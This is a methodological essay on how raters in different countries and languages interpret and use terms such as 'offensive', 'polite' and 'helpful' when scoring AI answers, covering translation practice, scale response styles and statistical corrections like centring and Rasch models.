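One of the comments that most divided the regions was a question about whether growing American support for adultery, abortion, same-sex marriage and even theft changes God's law. Most raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and the region containing India and Singapore called it offensive, while most in the other four regions did not.

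One rater might object that the comment insults gay people by putting same-sex marriage alongside theft. Another might object to the suggestion that popular opinion could change God's law. The second rater seems to use a broader concept, in which something can be offensive without insulting anyone. But both might define "offensive" as "deeply hurtful to decent people" and disagree only about what hurts such people. The scores don't show which is the case, because Davani and colleagues did not ask participants to explain their ratings or define the word.

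The split between regions may be due to chance. Each region's verdict could rest on as few as three people. If everyone in every region had a 50% chance of calling a comment offensive, the eight regions would still split four against four 27% of the time. With thousands of comments to choose from, researchers are bound to find striking examples.

Labels can also differ within English. Davani and colleagues compared their ratings with Perspective API, a commercial tool that detects "toxic" comments. Its predictions correlated most with the majority votes from Latin America and the Arab countries and least with those from Oceania and the Sinosphere. The researchers suspect that this is partly due to how workers are recruited for such tools. But in the dataset they took the comments from, "toxic" means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. A calm comment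 that calls for a group to lose its rights might drive people away without using any rude words, so the different label could explain some of the mismatch.

### What counts as polite

Several studies have compared what "polite" covers in English and Japanese. *Cross-cultural Analysis of the Concept of Politeness* surveyed ten American and ten Japanese adults in Tucson, Arizona, almost all of them graduate students, about "polite" and its usual Japanese translation, *teineina*. The questionnaire asked how they would explain "be polite to others" to their child, because asking for a definition seemed too difficult.

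The two groups gave similar answers. Both most often mentioned using the right words, such as "please" and "thank you", followed by considering other people's feelings. Both also thought it polite for a student to defer to a professor or avoid imposing. But Americans were more likely to call friendly behaviour polite.

The participants then ranked seven adjectives by how close they were to "polite" or *teineina*. All ten Japanese participants ranked "well-mannered" first or second, and seven ranked "respectful" that high, but only four did the same for "considerate", compared with eight of the Americans. Four Americans ranked "friendly" second or third, and no Japanese participant did. With groups this small, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time. A 1992 study by Sachiko Ide and colleagues makes the finding more credible. Its participants used the adjectives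 to judge various kinds of behaviour, and it also found that "polite" overlaps with "friendly" for Americans but not for Japanese people.

If this is right, a cheerful, joking chatbot could get a lower score for *teineina* than for "polite" even if Japanese and American users enjoyed its answers equally, because the two words would express different concepts. But the difference may depend on the translation. Haugh (2006), in *Emic Perspectives on the Positive-Negative Politeness Distinction*, describes Japanese politeness with two terms, *teinei* and *reigi tadashii*, and says that politeness in Japan traditionally includes being warm-hearted and kind. The Arizona study used *reigi tadashii* to translate "well-mannered", so it compared the whole of "polite" with only one of the two Japanese terms, which may be why the Japanese concept looked narrower.

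In *The lexical mapping of politeness in British English and Japanese*, Pizziconi uses a method that relies less on one pair of words. Native speakers judge the similarity of words like "polite", "kind" and "considerate", and the researcher plots the words on a map for each language, with similar words close together. Comparing the maps shows which neighbours a word has in each language. A developer could do the same with "helpful", "useful", "kind" and "thorough" before collecting any ratings.

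People who speak the same language can mean different things by the same word. Jonathan Culpeper, Jim O'Driscoll and Claire Hardaker compared British and American uses of "polite" in a large collection of texts. According to *what 'polite' means* (Separated by Common Language, 2023), the British word tended to appear near "sensible", "reasonable" and "fair", a group absent from the American results. "Respectful" was closer to "courteous" in Britain but to "compassionate" and "humane" in the United States. In tweets from a 36-hour period, British people often used "respectful" ironically.

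The words that appear near "polite" depend partly on what people write about, so they are only indirect evidence of its meaning. This evidence is still a reason for caution with PRISM, which has many British and American participants. If a British and an American participant both say they want respectful answers, one may mean good manners and the other kindness.

Restaurant orders show how hard it can be to tell a difference in meaning from a difference in convention. On the blog Separated by a Common Language, a linguist once argued that Americans find it more polite to leave "please" out of an order. Some readers, mostly British, refused to accept that an order without it could be polite. They might share the American idea that politeness means showing consideration for the waiter, but follow a different convention for showing it. Or saying "please" might be part of what they mean by "polite",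 in which case no amount of consideration could replace it.

### Respect for a decision or for a position

Haugh describes a host who, speaking Chinese, offered an Australian guest tea and biscuits. The guest wasn't hungry and refused with thanks, meaning to be considerate, but the host put biscuits on the guest's plate anyway. On Haugh's account, Chinese politeness involves restraint from the guest and sincerity from the host, so the host probably took the refusal as restraint and insisted to show that she meant the offer. Both wanted to treat the other well, but they understood the refusal differently, so they applied a shared concept to different cases.

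Cultures also differ in what they consider polite. Haugh argues that American politeness combines approval of the other person with respect for their freedom to pursue their own wishes. Japanese politeness depends more on acknowledging the group a person belongs to and their position within it, and includes an "upward-looking" respect. In Australia, a talk show host can politely tease a guest as long as the teasing is friendly.

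Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have decided to leave a doctoral programme and asks for help writing to their professor. One answer is casual and supplies a good letter at once. Another is formal and courteous but urges the user to ask for the professor's advice before deciding. A rater who associates respect with freedom of choice may prefer the first answer, while one who associates it with social position may prefer the second because it shows more regard for the professor. If the principle is only "answer respectfully", each answer follows it under one of these meanings of respect.

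It is uncertain whether raters would divide along national lines. Haugh bases the account on earlier scholarship, talk shows and personal observation, and offers the categories as hypotheses about mainstream speakers. In *Revisiting the conceptualisation of politeness in English and Japanese* (2004), Haugh had argued that politeness is hard to define in the same way across cultures, but that different cultures' ideas of it may still share some elements. The Arizona answers about "please" and other people's feelings fit that view.

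### What people want from an assistant

There is much less evidence on helpfulness. Nobody seems to have asked raters in several countries what they mean by "helpful" when they score a language model's answer. The closest studies are about what people want from AI.

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about one imaginary system, such as one that manages a home or analyses how people learn, and described their ideal version. On a scale from 1 to 5, Chinese participants rated a sense of connection with the AI higher than European Americans did, at 3.81 on average compared with 2.61. They rated control over it lower than European Americans did, at 3.72 compared with 4.21. A habit of giving high scores can't explain both results, because it would have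 raised both Chinese averages.

Participants also chose between nine pairs of descriptions. The table shows how many preferred the more active or humanlike option in four of them.

| The ideal AI | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
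| Behaves differently across situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |

The differences are large, but Ge and colleagues call the findings preliminary. The measures were new, and the groups also differed in age, gender and income, although the results held when the researchers controlled for these. The survey did not cover chatbots specifically. Someone who wants a connection with an AI might consider warmth part of being helpful, or might see the two as separate and want both.

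The results don't show a general contrast between East and West either. In *Coimagining the Future of Voice Assistants with Cultural Sensitivity* (2024), people in the United States and Japan wrote conversations with a voice assistant, and the Americans were more likely to write about personal topics and build a relationship with it.

The largest source is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. In December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. One question was what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Claude then sorted each person's wish into a single main category.

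What people wanted most from AI varied by region. In East Asia, 19% mainly wanted help with personal change, such as in their health or emotional life, compared with 14% worldwide. Learning was the main wish of 14% in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% worldwide. People in North America and Oceania were especially likely to want help managing their lives.

These figures fit well with a shared meaning of "helpful". A student who wants a tutor and a parent who wants help with a schedule can both take the word to mean "brings me closer to my goal", but they would score an answer about algebra differently because their goals differ. The interviews covered only people who already used Claude, and the differences also depend on how Claude interpreted answers in 70 languages.

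One interviewee in South Korea earned excellent grades by memorising what AI produced, and felt ashamed of it. One rater might call those answers helpful because the student asked for them and got good grades, while another might call them unhelpful because the student learned little.

Changing the facts of a case can help show whether two raters share a concept. Suppose both raters learn that the course was a formality in a subject the student will never need again. If the second rater now calls the answers helpful, both probably judge help by whether it serves the student's real interests, and they disagreed about what those interests were. If the second rater still insists that doing someone's thinking for them is never help, their concept of help includes a condition that the first rater's doesn't.

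### Asking raters what they understood

Survey researchers use cognitive interviews to check how people understand a question. An interviewer gives someone the real task and asks them to think aloud as they do it, or asks follow-up questions afterwards, such as "What does 'helpful' mean to you here?" or "Can you put the question in your own words?" The researchers then compare the explanations to find people who gave similar scores for different reasons, or different scores for the same reason.

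The follow-up questions matter because a person's first answer can leave out a lot. In Anthropic's interviews, many people first said they wanted to be more productive. When asked what that would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families.

To learn what a rater means by "offensive", an interviewer could ask which people a comment offends and whether it would still be offensive if none of them read it. For "respectful", the interviewer could ask for an example of an answer that is respectful but unfriendly. A rater who can't imagine one probably treats friendliness as part of respect.

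In the Brazilian and German example, the most useful question to ask raters may be what would have raised their score. If the Brazilians ask for the deadline for claiming benefits and the Germans ask for a kinder opening, the two groups are probably judging different qualities. If both want the deadline but the Germans add that they never give more than 70, the gap more likely comes from how they use the scale.

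The 10 to 20 interviews that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend would probably reveal common interpretations but could miss rare ones. If one rater in five holds a particular interpretation, ten interviews have an 89% chance of including at least one such rater. If one in twenty holds it, the chance is 40% with ten interviews and 64% with twenty. A developer comparing countries would need 10 to 20 interviews in each country. The interviews wouldn't measure how common each interpretation is, but the developer could find out by asking all raters a multiple-choice question that lists the interpretations.

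Raters can't always say why they gave a score, and some will invent a sensible reason when asked. An interviewer's questions can also influence their explanations, since a rater who hadn't thought about tone may start to when asked about it. It therefore helps to let raters think aloud before asking anything specific, and to check whether their explanations predict how they score other answers.

The interviews should take place in the raters' own languages, but the team will probably compare them in one language, often English. Haugh (2016), in *The role of English as a scientific metalanguage for research in pragmatics*, warns that the language of analysis can affect how researchers understand what they study. If the team files every Brazilian explanation of *útil* and every German explanation of *hilfreich* under "helpful", it could miss the difference in meaning it was looking for.

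## Translating guidelines, prompts and answers

A developer who collects ratings in several languages may have to translate the rating guidelines, the prompt, and the answer. If translation changes any of these, raters can give different scores even when they would agree about the answer if they read it in a shared language.

Suppose an American team asks raters how respectful some financial advice is and wants to ask German raters the same question. If the team translates "respectful" as *höflich*, which mostly means polite, the German raters may give a high score to an answer that is courteous but condescending. If the user's joking question sounds earnest in German, a playful reply will seem flippant. The translator of the answer must also choose between the familiar *du* and the formal *Sie* for "you", so the German advice may sound chummy or stiff even though the English was neither.

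Some teams translate only the prompt and let the model answer in each language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind by government AI safety institutes and similar bodies. Annotators judged whether two models' responses to risky requests in ten languages were acceptable. When the verdict on a prompt differed between English and another language, the responses themselves differed in content in more than 80% of cases. Translating one fixed answer removes this difference, but people then judge a text that the model might never have written in their language.

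### One definition in English and German

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave American and German raters the same definitions in their own languages. The English definition of toxicity covers "rudeness, disrespect, threats, or attacks on particular cultural, racial, or gender groups". The German version is a close translation, but some of its words may lead raters to different decisions.

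| English | German | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| rudeness | *Unhöflichkeit* | "Rude" can describe a crude joke aimed at nobody. *Unhöflichkeit* is closer to bad manners towards someone. |
| disrespect | *Respektlosigkeit* | Both words can mean contempt for a person or a failure to defer to authority. Raters in the two countries may think of different cases first. |
| racial groups | *rassische Gruppen* | Many Germans avoid this word because of its Nazi associations and would say "ethnic". |
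| gender groups | *geschlechtsspezifische Gruppen* | The German can suggest groups for one sex, such as a men's choir, rather than men or women in general. |

Translation also changed the texts that people judged. In one prompt, a user asked why women are such a "pain in the ass", and the model repeated the phrase to reject it. The translation program DeepL turned the phrase into *Nervensäge*, a mild and slightly comic word for a nuisance. An American could therefore call the answer rude because of a vulgar phrase that the German version didn't contain. In another prompt, DeepL turned a slang insult into a literal compound that isn't an ordinary German insult. A native speaker had checked the translations for equivalent meaning, which *Nervensäge* arguably has, but toxicity also depends on tone.

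### Back-translation and team translation

Survey researchers have long dealt with such problems, because translating a questionnaire is their most common way of making it usable in several countries, as Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg note in *Questionnaires in Translation*. A popular check is back-translation. One person translates the English text into German, and a second person, who hasn't seen the original, translates the German into English. The team then looks for differences between the two English texts.

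Back-translation finds omissions and plain mistakes. It would probably find nothing wrong with the definition of toxicity, because *Unhöflichkeit* can come back as "rudeness" and *Respektlosigkeit* as "disrespect". This shows that the words are reasonable translations of each other, but not that people apply them to the same remarks. A skilled back-translator can also hide awkward German by guessing what it was meant to say and writing good English. Back-translation can even make a good translation look wrong. If a German team replaced "disrespect" with a phrase for talking down to people, because pretests showed that raters understood it better, the back-translation would differ from the original English.

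The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines, a handbook hosted by the University of Michigan, now recommend team translation and consider back-translation out of step with current research. Their model is TRAPD, short for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Behr et al. (2020), in *Documenting Survey Translation*, define each step. Applied to the definition of toxicity, the process could go like this:

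1. Two people translate the text independently. For "rudeness", one writes *Unhöflichkeit* and the other *Grobheit*, which is closer to coarseness.
2. A reviewer meets both translators to reconcile the versions. They notice that they disagree about whether a crude joke counts, and that the English definition doesn't settle this.
3. An adjudicator makes the final decision. Here that means asking the developers what they want to measure, and perhaps changing the English as well.
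4. The team pretests the German text on people like the future raters. It could ask them to think aloud while judging a crude joke and a courteous insult.
5. The team documents the rejected versions and the reasons for the final wording. If German scores later turn out lower, other researchers can check whether the wording might be responsible.

The second step is the main advantage of team translation for rating guidelines, because two translators who choose different words have a reason to discuss what the original means. A successful back-translation doesn't prompt that discussion. Team translation takes more people and more time, so it is practical for a one-page guideline, but hardly anyone will do it for thousands of model answers.

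### Adapting a text to a country

Even an excellent translation can leave people judging something that makes little sense where they live. The institutes' test included prompts about trying to violate copyright, including one about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute had the Cantonese prompts written for Hong Kong, but judged the responses from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the prompt no longer tested whether a model would help someone break the law there.

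A team could replace the poem with a recent book that is still under copyright in each country. This changes the prompt's content but keeps its purpose. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each language and culture because literal translation proved insufficient. They acknowledge, however, that equivalence is hard to achieve even when people rewrite prompts from scratch.

Adaptation also weakens the crossed design, because people in different countries no longer judge exactly the same item. One compromise is to include some prompts that need no adaptation, such as a request to shorten an email, and adapt the rest. If ratings differ much more between countries on the adapted prompts, the adaptation may be the reason.

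The instructions to annotators raise the same problem. Singapore's institute wrote a detailed annotation guide, and each participating institute then judged responses in one to three languages. For most types of harm, a response was acceptable if it didn't "endorse" or "enable" the harm. These words were hard to apply even within one language. One prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test needs and suggested consulting a professional. A language model used as a judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human annotator thought its tone and detail seemed to endorse the plan.

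If annotators worked from an English guide, each had to decide what "endorse" means for an answer in Farsi or Korean. If an institute translated the guide, its word for "endorse" could make the standard stricter or more lenient. Either way, different people judged each language, and most languages had few annotators. The finding that models were slightly less safe outside English may therefore partly reflect how strict the annotators were.

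*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a later test by the same network, in which participants machine-translated the instructions for the tested AI agents and the AI judges to see how this affected the agents' output and the judges' reasoning. Singapore again supplied the guides for human annotators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), published in November, found no later joint test by the network.

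### Keeping everything in English

A developer can avoid translation by using English everywhere, as PRISM and the offensiveness study in 21 countries did. Every rater then reads the same words, so translation can't explain differences in their ratings. But this excludes people who don't read English well, and those who do may be younger, better educated or more familiar with American culture than their neighbours. A comparison of English-speaking Brazilians with English-speaking Germans could miss a difference between the two populations.

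Reading in a second language may also change the judgement itself. Bilingual people often say that swearing feels weaker in a language they learned later. Suppose Germans would rate a German insult 70 for offensiveness, and Americans would rate its English equivalent 70 too. If the English insult feels weaker to Germans, they might rate it 50. The developer would conclude that Germans are harder to offend, although both groups react equally to insults in their own language.

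*Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on rating in a second language, though its task, scoring how similar two sentences are in meaning from 0 to 5, is much less emotional. The researchers took 200 Chinese sentence pairs that 19 native speakers had rated and had professional translators correct the English versions. Four groups of five people then rated the English pairs. One group was native English speakers, and the other three were Chinese professional translators, Chinese overseas students and Chinese general users.

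The native English speakers disagreed with one another more about the English sentences than the Chinese raters did about the Chinese ones. The professional translators' ratings resembled those of the native English speakers, while the general users' ratings resembled those of the Chinese raters. Wang and colleagues suspect that the general users translated the sentences back into Chinese, perhaps with software, and judged the translations. If they are right, a study that uses English throughout still involves translation, which raters do privately and nobody checks.

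The study is small, and its figures don't all support the same conclusion. On one measure, where 0 means identical distributions, the difference between the English and Chinese ratings was 0.69 for uncontroversial pairs and 0.94 for contentious ones. Wang and colleagues call this not substantial, yet they describe the difference in the plotted ratings as substantial. They also trained the Chinese raters in several rounds and describe no such training for the English speakers, which could explain some of the greater disagreement in English. The difference between translators and general users is harder to dismiss, because both groups had five members and read the same English text, but a few unusual raters could still produce it in groups that small.

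### Americans and Germans with defined criteria

Ali and colleagues' main experiment is one of the few in which people in two countries rated translations of the same model answers on defined criteria. It had 1,095 participants: 563 living in the United States, 525 in Germany and seven who didn't give a country. Each participant rated five of 1,761 pairs of prompts and responses, all on topics related to gender. For each of five criteria, they marked on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the response had a certain quality, which produced 27,375 ratings in total.

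The researchers write that clear definitions ensured "consistent interpretation across cultural contexts". Their main results concern gender, politics, age and ethnicity. The comparison of countries in the supplement shows no statistically significant difference on any criterion. An odds ratio below 1 in the table means Germans were less inclined than Americans to agree that a response had the quality being rated, after controlling for the other characteristics. The ranges are derived from the published estimates and p-values.

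| Criterion | Odds ratio, Germany compared with US | Approximate 95% range | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.93 | 0.80–1.08 | 0.33 |
| Helpfulness | 0.86 | 0.73–1.01 | 0.07 |
| Sensitivity and openness | 0.98 | 0.85–1.13 | 0.77 |
| Stereotypical bias | 0.89 | 0.77–1.03 | 0.12 |
| Emotional awareness | 1.08 | 0.93–1.25 | 0.33 |

These results rule out large differences between the countries' ratings but not moderate ones. For toxicity, the odds ratio for men compared with women was 0.82, which the researchers treat as an important finding. A difference of that size between Germany and the United States would fall within the range in the table.

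Similar ratings also don't show that people understood the definitions the same way. The survey showed each participant only one language, chosen using their recruitment profile, so country, the language of the definitions and the language of the answers changed together. If Germans were stricter about toxicity but read milder translations, the two effects could cancel out. The *Nervensäge* example makes this a realistic possibility.

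Agreement within groups also doesn't show whether raters differ over the meaning of a definition or over the answers. For toxicity, Ali and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44 within groups such as women or conservatives, so people in the same group still disagreed a good deal after reading a definition.

Varying only the definition would give better evidence. Researchers could ask people fluent in both languages to rate the same English answers, randomly giving each person either the English or the German definition. If the scores differed by more than chance, the translated definition would be the cause. Researchers could also withhold the definition from half the participants in each country, as the offensiveness study did, and test whether seeing it brings the countries' ratings closer together.

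It would also help to have raters judge a few diagnostic cases, such as a crude joke aimed at nobody and a courteous statement that women shouldn't vote. If Americans called only the joke toxic and Germans called only the statement toxic, the two groups would have the same average score even though they applied the definition in opposite ways. The existing data can't show this pattern for individual answers because each pair had only about three raters, or one or two per country.

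### Labels that developers copy from one language to another

Developers often attach the English label to a translation instead of collecting new ratings. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) did this in *PolyGuard* to train a program that detects harmful requests and responses in 17 languages. About 1.47 million of its 1.91 million training examples are machine translations. This practice is sound only if a translation is as harmful as its original.

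To check, the researchers took 50 examples in each of 16 languages. Three people fluent in English and the other language labelled both the English text and its translation as harmful or safe. The majority labels for the English and the translation agreed almost perfectly, with an average alpha of 0.94. Agreement was perfect for French, Spanish and Swedish and lowest for Japanese, at 0.76. If half the examples were harmful, an alpha of 0.76 means that about six of the 50 labels changed, compared with one at the more typical 0.96.

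The three people agreed much less with one another, with an alpha between 0.33 and 0.48 depending on the language. Alpha was about the same for originals and translations. So replacing the raters would probably change more labels than translating the text did.

But the same people labelled both versions, which makes agreement more likely. Someone who has just called a request harmful in English will hesitate to call its translation safe, particularly after being asked how good the translation is. The result shows that bilingual people think the translations preserve harmfulness, but not that someone who reads only Japanese would give the same label as someone who reads only English. With only two labels, the comparison would also miss a translation that made a request seem considerably milder but still harmful.

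### How much rewording changes the scores

Translation always changes the wording, and wording affects scores even within one language. A change in score after translation therefore has to be compared with the change from ordinary rewording. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) applies this control to tests of stereotypes in language models. The test gives a model a short context and two continuations, one stereotyped and one counter-stereotyped, and uses the model's word probabilities to calculate how strongly it favours the stereotype. A score of 0.5 means no preference.

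Ten models averaged 0.536 on 362 English items and scored lower in all seven other languages, by 0.007 in Spanish and 0.030 in Hindi. An auditor could conclude from the lower score that the models are less biased in Hindi than in English.

The study then measured how much rewording the English items changed the score. It machine-translated the items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, and had a language model rewrite some of them. Rewording typically changed a model's average by 0.008, so the Spanish drop was no larger than rewording alone could produce. The drops in Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger.

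An item's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording, but at only 0.23 with its score after translation. When another model reworded the Hindi and Spanish items in their own languages, the scores before and after correlated at 0.84 and 0.82. The Hindi scores were fairly stable, but their pattern differed from the English one. A lower average in Hindi doesn't show that the models are fairer in Hindi, because they may favour stereotypes on different items.

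Bad translations explain only part of this. The name Ebony, for example, became a kind of wood, and in 37 cases the two continuations became identical, mostly because the target language doesn't distinguish "he" from "she" in that sentence. A language model rated 69% of the remaining translations fully faithful. The figure was lowest for Korean, at 55%, mainly because the two continuations used different levels of politeness. Among the faithful translations, the correlation with English rose only to 0.27.

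These are models' scores, so they say nothing directly about people. But the same control would work for human ratings. Take 50 English answers, and prepare a reworded English version and a German translation of each. Then show every bilingual rater one randomly chosen version of each answer. If $E_j$, $W_j$ and $G_j$ are the average scores of answer $j$ in the original, reworded and German versions, the two changes are

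$$\text{rewording}_j = W_j - E_j, \qquad \text{translation}_j = G_j - E_j$$

Suppose rewording typically moves an answer's score by 8 points, up as often as down. Then an 8-point drop after translation is not unusual. But if the 50 translations score 5 points lower on average and the rewordings don't, the language or the translation is probably responsible, because chance would typically produce a gap of at most about 1.6 points between the two averages. The researchers should also check whether the answers that score well in English still score well in German. If answers that score well continue to do so much more consistently after rewording than after translation, the translation has changed which answers people prefer, even if the averages match.

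The rewordings have to differ from the originals about as much as a translation does. In Kumar's study, translating English sentences into German and back often returned them unchanged, so the effect of rewording looked smaller than it might have otherwise. One rewording of an instruction isn't enough, because there is only one sentence to compare. A team could write five English versions of "rate how respectful the answer is" and measure how much the average score varies between them before attributing a gap to the German version.

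Bilingual people may rate answers differently from people who speak only German, so a developer needs ratings from both. The first step of TRAPD already produces two independent German versions, so the developer can check how much wording affects scores. If Germans score the two versions 10 points apart on a typical answer, a 15-point gap between Germans and Americans on one answer is weak evidence of a difference in opinion. If the two versions get nearly the same score on every answer, wording is less likely to explain the gap. But this comparison can't detect a German habit of giving low scores.

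## How people use rating scales, and what pairwise choices change

Even with a perfect translation, Germans might give lower scores than Brazilians to answers they like just as much. In *When difference doesn't mean different* (2018), Ipsos writes that people in some countries tend to favour certain ratings in opinion polls "regardless of what is asked", a habit researchers call a response style. Developers can address it by adjusting the scores, having everyone rate the same few cases, or asking people to choose between answers instead of scoring them. Some of these remedies remove real opinions along with the habit.

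### Agreeing, choosing extremes and staying in the middle

Acquiescence is the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. It matters when raters are asked how much they agree that an answer is helpful or toxic, as in the study of Americans and Germans that used defined criteria. A rater with this habit will rate an answer as both more helpful and more toxic than they otherwise would. The Germans in that study agreed slightly less than the Americans on four of the five criteria, including helpfulness and toxicity. Weaker acquiescence among the Germans would produce this pattern, but so could chance.

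*Clusters of cultures*, a study of European attitudes to family and gender, cites research that found more acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. Two larger comparisons link acquiescence to power distance, the extent to which people accept inequalities of power. One, *Cross-cultural application of a practice-oriented acquiescence measure*, covers 236,089 consumers in 30 countries. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017) summarises the other, which covers 26 countries.

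Acquiescence also depends on the format of the question. *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles* reports that when people compared themselves with short portraits of others, acquiescence was strongest in cultures that favour self-reliance. A developer therefore can't measure a country's acquiescence in an opinion poll and subtract it from scores on a slider.

Extreme responding is a preference for the ends of the scale, and midpoint responding is a preference for the centre. Two groups of raters might agree that one answer deserves 70 and another 30. If the first group places its scores one and a half times as far from the midpoint of 50, it gives 80 and 20. If the second group halves the distance, it gives 60 and 40. The first group then looks more enthusiastic about the good answer and harsher about the bad one, and adding a constant to either group's scores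 can't correct both differences.

According to an article on the market-research site Research Live, respondents in Brazil and Mexico gave the most extreme answers, followed by those in India, Russia and China. Japanese respondents gave far fewer and chose the midpoint more often. *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles* also describes Americans as more likely than Japanese people to choose endpoints. *The Use of Demographics and Psychographics to Study Product Effects* repeats a broader claim, that Asians use the middle of the scale when rating how much they like a product. The difference between Chinese and Japanese respondents is a good reason not to correct scores by continent.

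These habits can change a study's conclusions. One study of 45 countries found that people in more developed countries reported more intense experiences of love, up to a point after which the relationship seemed to reverse. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, reanalysed the data with a model that let countries differ in extreme responding. The standardised estimate for the curve shrank from −0.29 to −0.14 and was no longer clearly different from zero, which casts doubt on the original finding but doesn't disprove it. They recommend trying several corrections, because each rests on different assumptions and it isn't obvious which is best.

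### Judging by local standards

Even people who use the whole scale carefully may rate themselves by comparison with those around them. In *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, Heine, Lehman and colleagues call this the reference-group effect and illustrate it with height. A man of 175 cm may feel tall where the average man is about 173 cm, while a man of 180 cm may feel short where the average is 183 cm. If both rate their own height on that basis, the shorter man gets the higher score.

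Heine and colleagues suspected that this effect was hiding cultural differences. They collected 76 comparisons of individualism and collectivism between East Asians and North Americans. Only 42 went in the direction most theories predict, about as many as chance would produce. Yet when they showed 14 academic specialists on Japan a common questionnaire on the subject, most expected the predicted difference on every item, of which there were 23.

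The researchers then questioned 27 Canadians who had taught in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Participants rated themselves without a stated comparison, then compared with most Japanese people and with most North Americans, in varying order. Naming a comparison group from the other culture increased the expected differences. This fits the reference-group effect, but the question may also invite stereotypes. A Canadian who believes that Japanese people are conformist will claim to be more independent than most Japanese people, whether or not that is true.

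*What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* looks for the effect in self-ratings of social status. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots, average ratings should be unrelated to national wealth, but in two large international surveys, people in richer countries rated themselves clearly higher. The paper concludes that researchers can take differences in scores more at face value. That conclusion is too strong, because local comparison could shrink a difference without removing it, and Heine and colleagues never claimed that people use only local standards. Status may also be a special case, since most people have some idea whether their country is rich. For conscientiousness, *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* found that national averages of self-ratings did not correspond to behavioural and demographic signs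 of the trait.

People need a standard to rate a chatbot's answers, just as they do to rate themselves. A German used to clear advice from the local job centre might give an answer about unemployment benefits 65, while a Brazilian used to long queues gives the same answer 80. This gap distorts a comparison of the answer's quality, but it may correctly predict which users will be satisfied, so the developer shouldn't necessarily correct it.

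### What adjusting the scores removes

The simplest correction for a generous or harsh rater is centring, which subtracts the rater's own average from each of their scores. Standardising also divides the result by the rater's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out their scores are. Suppose rater X scores answer P at 90 and answer Q at 70, while rater Y scores them at 60 and 65.

| | Answer P | Answer Q |
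|---|---|---|
| Rater X | 90 | 70 |
| Rater Y | 60 | 65 |
| Average score | 75 | 67.5 |
| Average after centring | +3.75 | −3.75 |
| Average after standardising | 0 | 0 |
| Raters who would choose it | 1 | 1 |

X's average is 80, so X's centred scores are +10 and −10. Y's average is 62.5, so Y's are −2.5 and +2.5. P still leads by 7.5 points, as before. When every rater has scored every answer, centring can't change the gap between two answers, because a harsh rater lowers both equally. Centring matters when different raters scored different answers, but then it assumes that each rater saw an equally good set of answers.

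Standardising does change the result. X's scores become +1 and −1, and Y's become −1 and +1, so P and Q tie, as they would if each rater just picked one. This is right if X and Y have equally strong preferences and X just uses more of the scale. But X may have just lost a job and badly need the deadline that only P mentions, while Y barely sees a difference. Standardising then hides that P matters much more to X than Q does to Y. It can also magnify noise, since a rater whose scores of 60 and 61 differ only by accident has as much influence as X.

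Both corrections remove any dislike of the answers that a whole country shares. If Brazilians score three answers 80, 70 and 60 and Germans score them 50, 40 and 30, both sets become +10, 0 and −10 after centring. This is an improvement if Germans are merely harsh scorers, but if the model writes bad German, it removes the evidence. A reward model that only compares answers to the same prompt may do well without knowing the gap between countries, but a company deciding which language to improve needs that information.

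### Estimating a rater's severity

The many-facet Rasch model estimates how harsh each rater is and how good or bad each item is at the same time. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied it to 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. People answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. The model compares the chances that rater $j$ gives comment $n$ label $k$ rather than the next lower label on question $i$:

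$$\log \frac{P(\text{label } k)}{P(\text{label } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the comment's hate speech score and $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the criterion. Genocide is a more difficult criterion than insult, because fewer comments are hateful enough to meet it. $\alpha_j$ is the rater's severity, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for moving up to label $k$. A severe rater in this model is less likely to give a high label. If the questions were about helpfulness, a severe rater would be less likely to call an answer helpful.

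For a comment with a score of 1 and a criterion with a difficulty of 0.5 and a threshold of 0, a rater of severity 0 has log-odds of 0.5 of choosing the higher of the two neighbouring labels over the lower one. This is a chance of about 62%. For a rater of severity 1, the log-odds are −0.5 and the chance is about 38%, so some disagreement between them is expected. Kennedy and colleagues point out that each rater's consistency is what matters, because a stable severity can be estimated and removed.

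They also trained a language model to predict the labels, with each rater's severity as an input. A developer could train a reward model in the same way. But all 11,143 raters were in the United States, so the study doesn't show how well a single severity per rater works across countries.

*Rating the Raters* applies the same method to nine language models. It fixes the comment scores and criterion difficulties at the values estimated from people and estimates only the models' severities and thresholds. All nine models were less severe than the median person, so they rated comments as hateful more readily.

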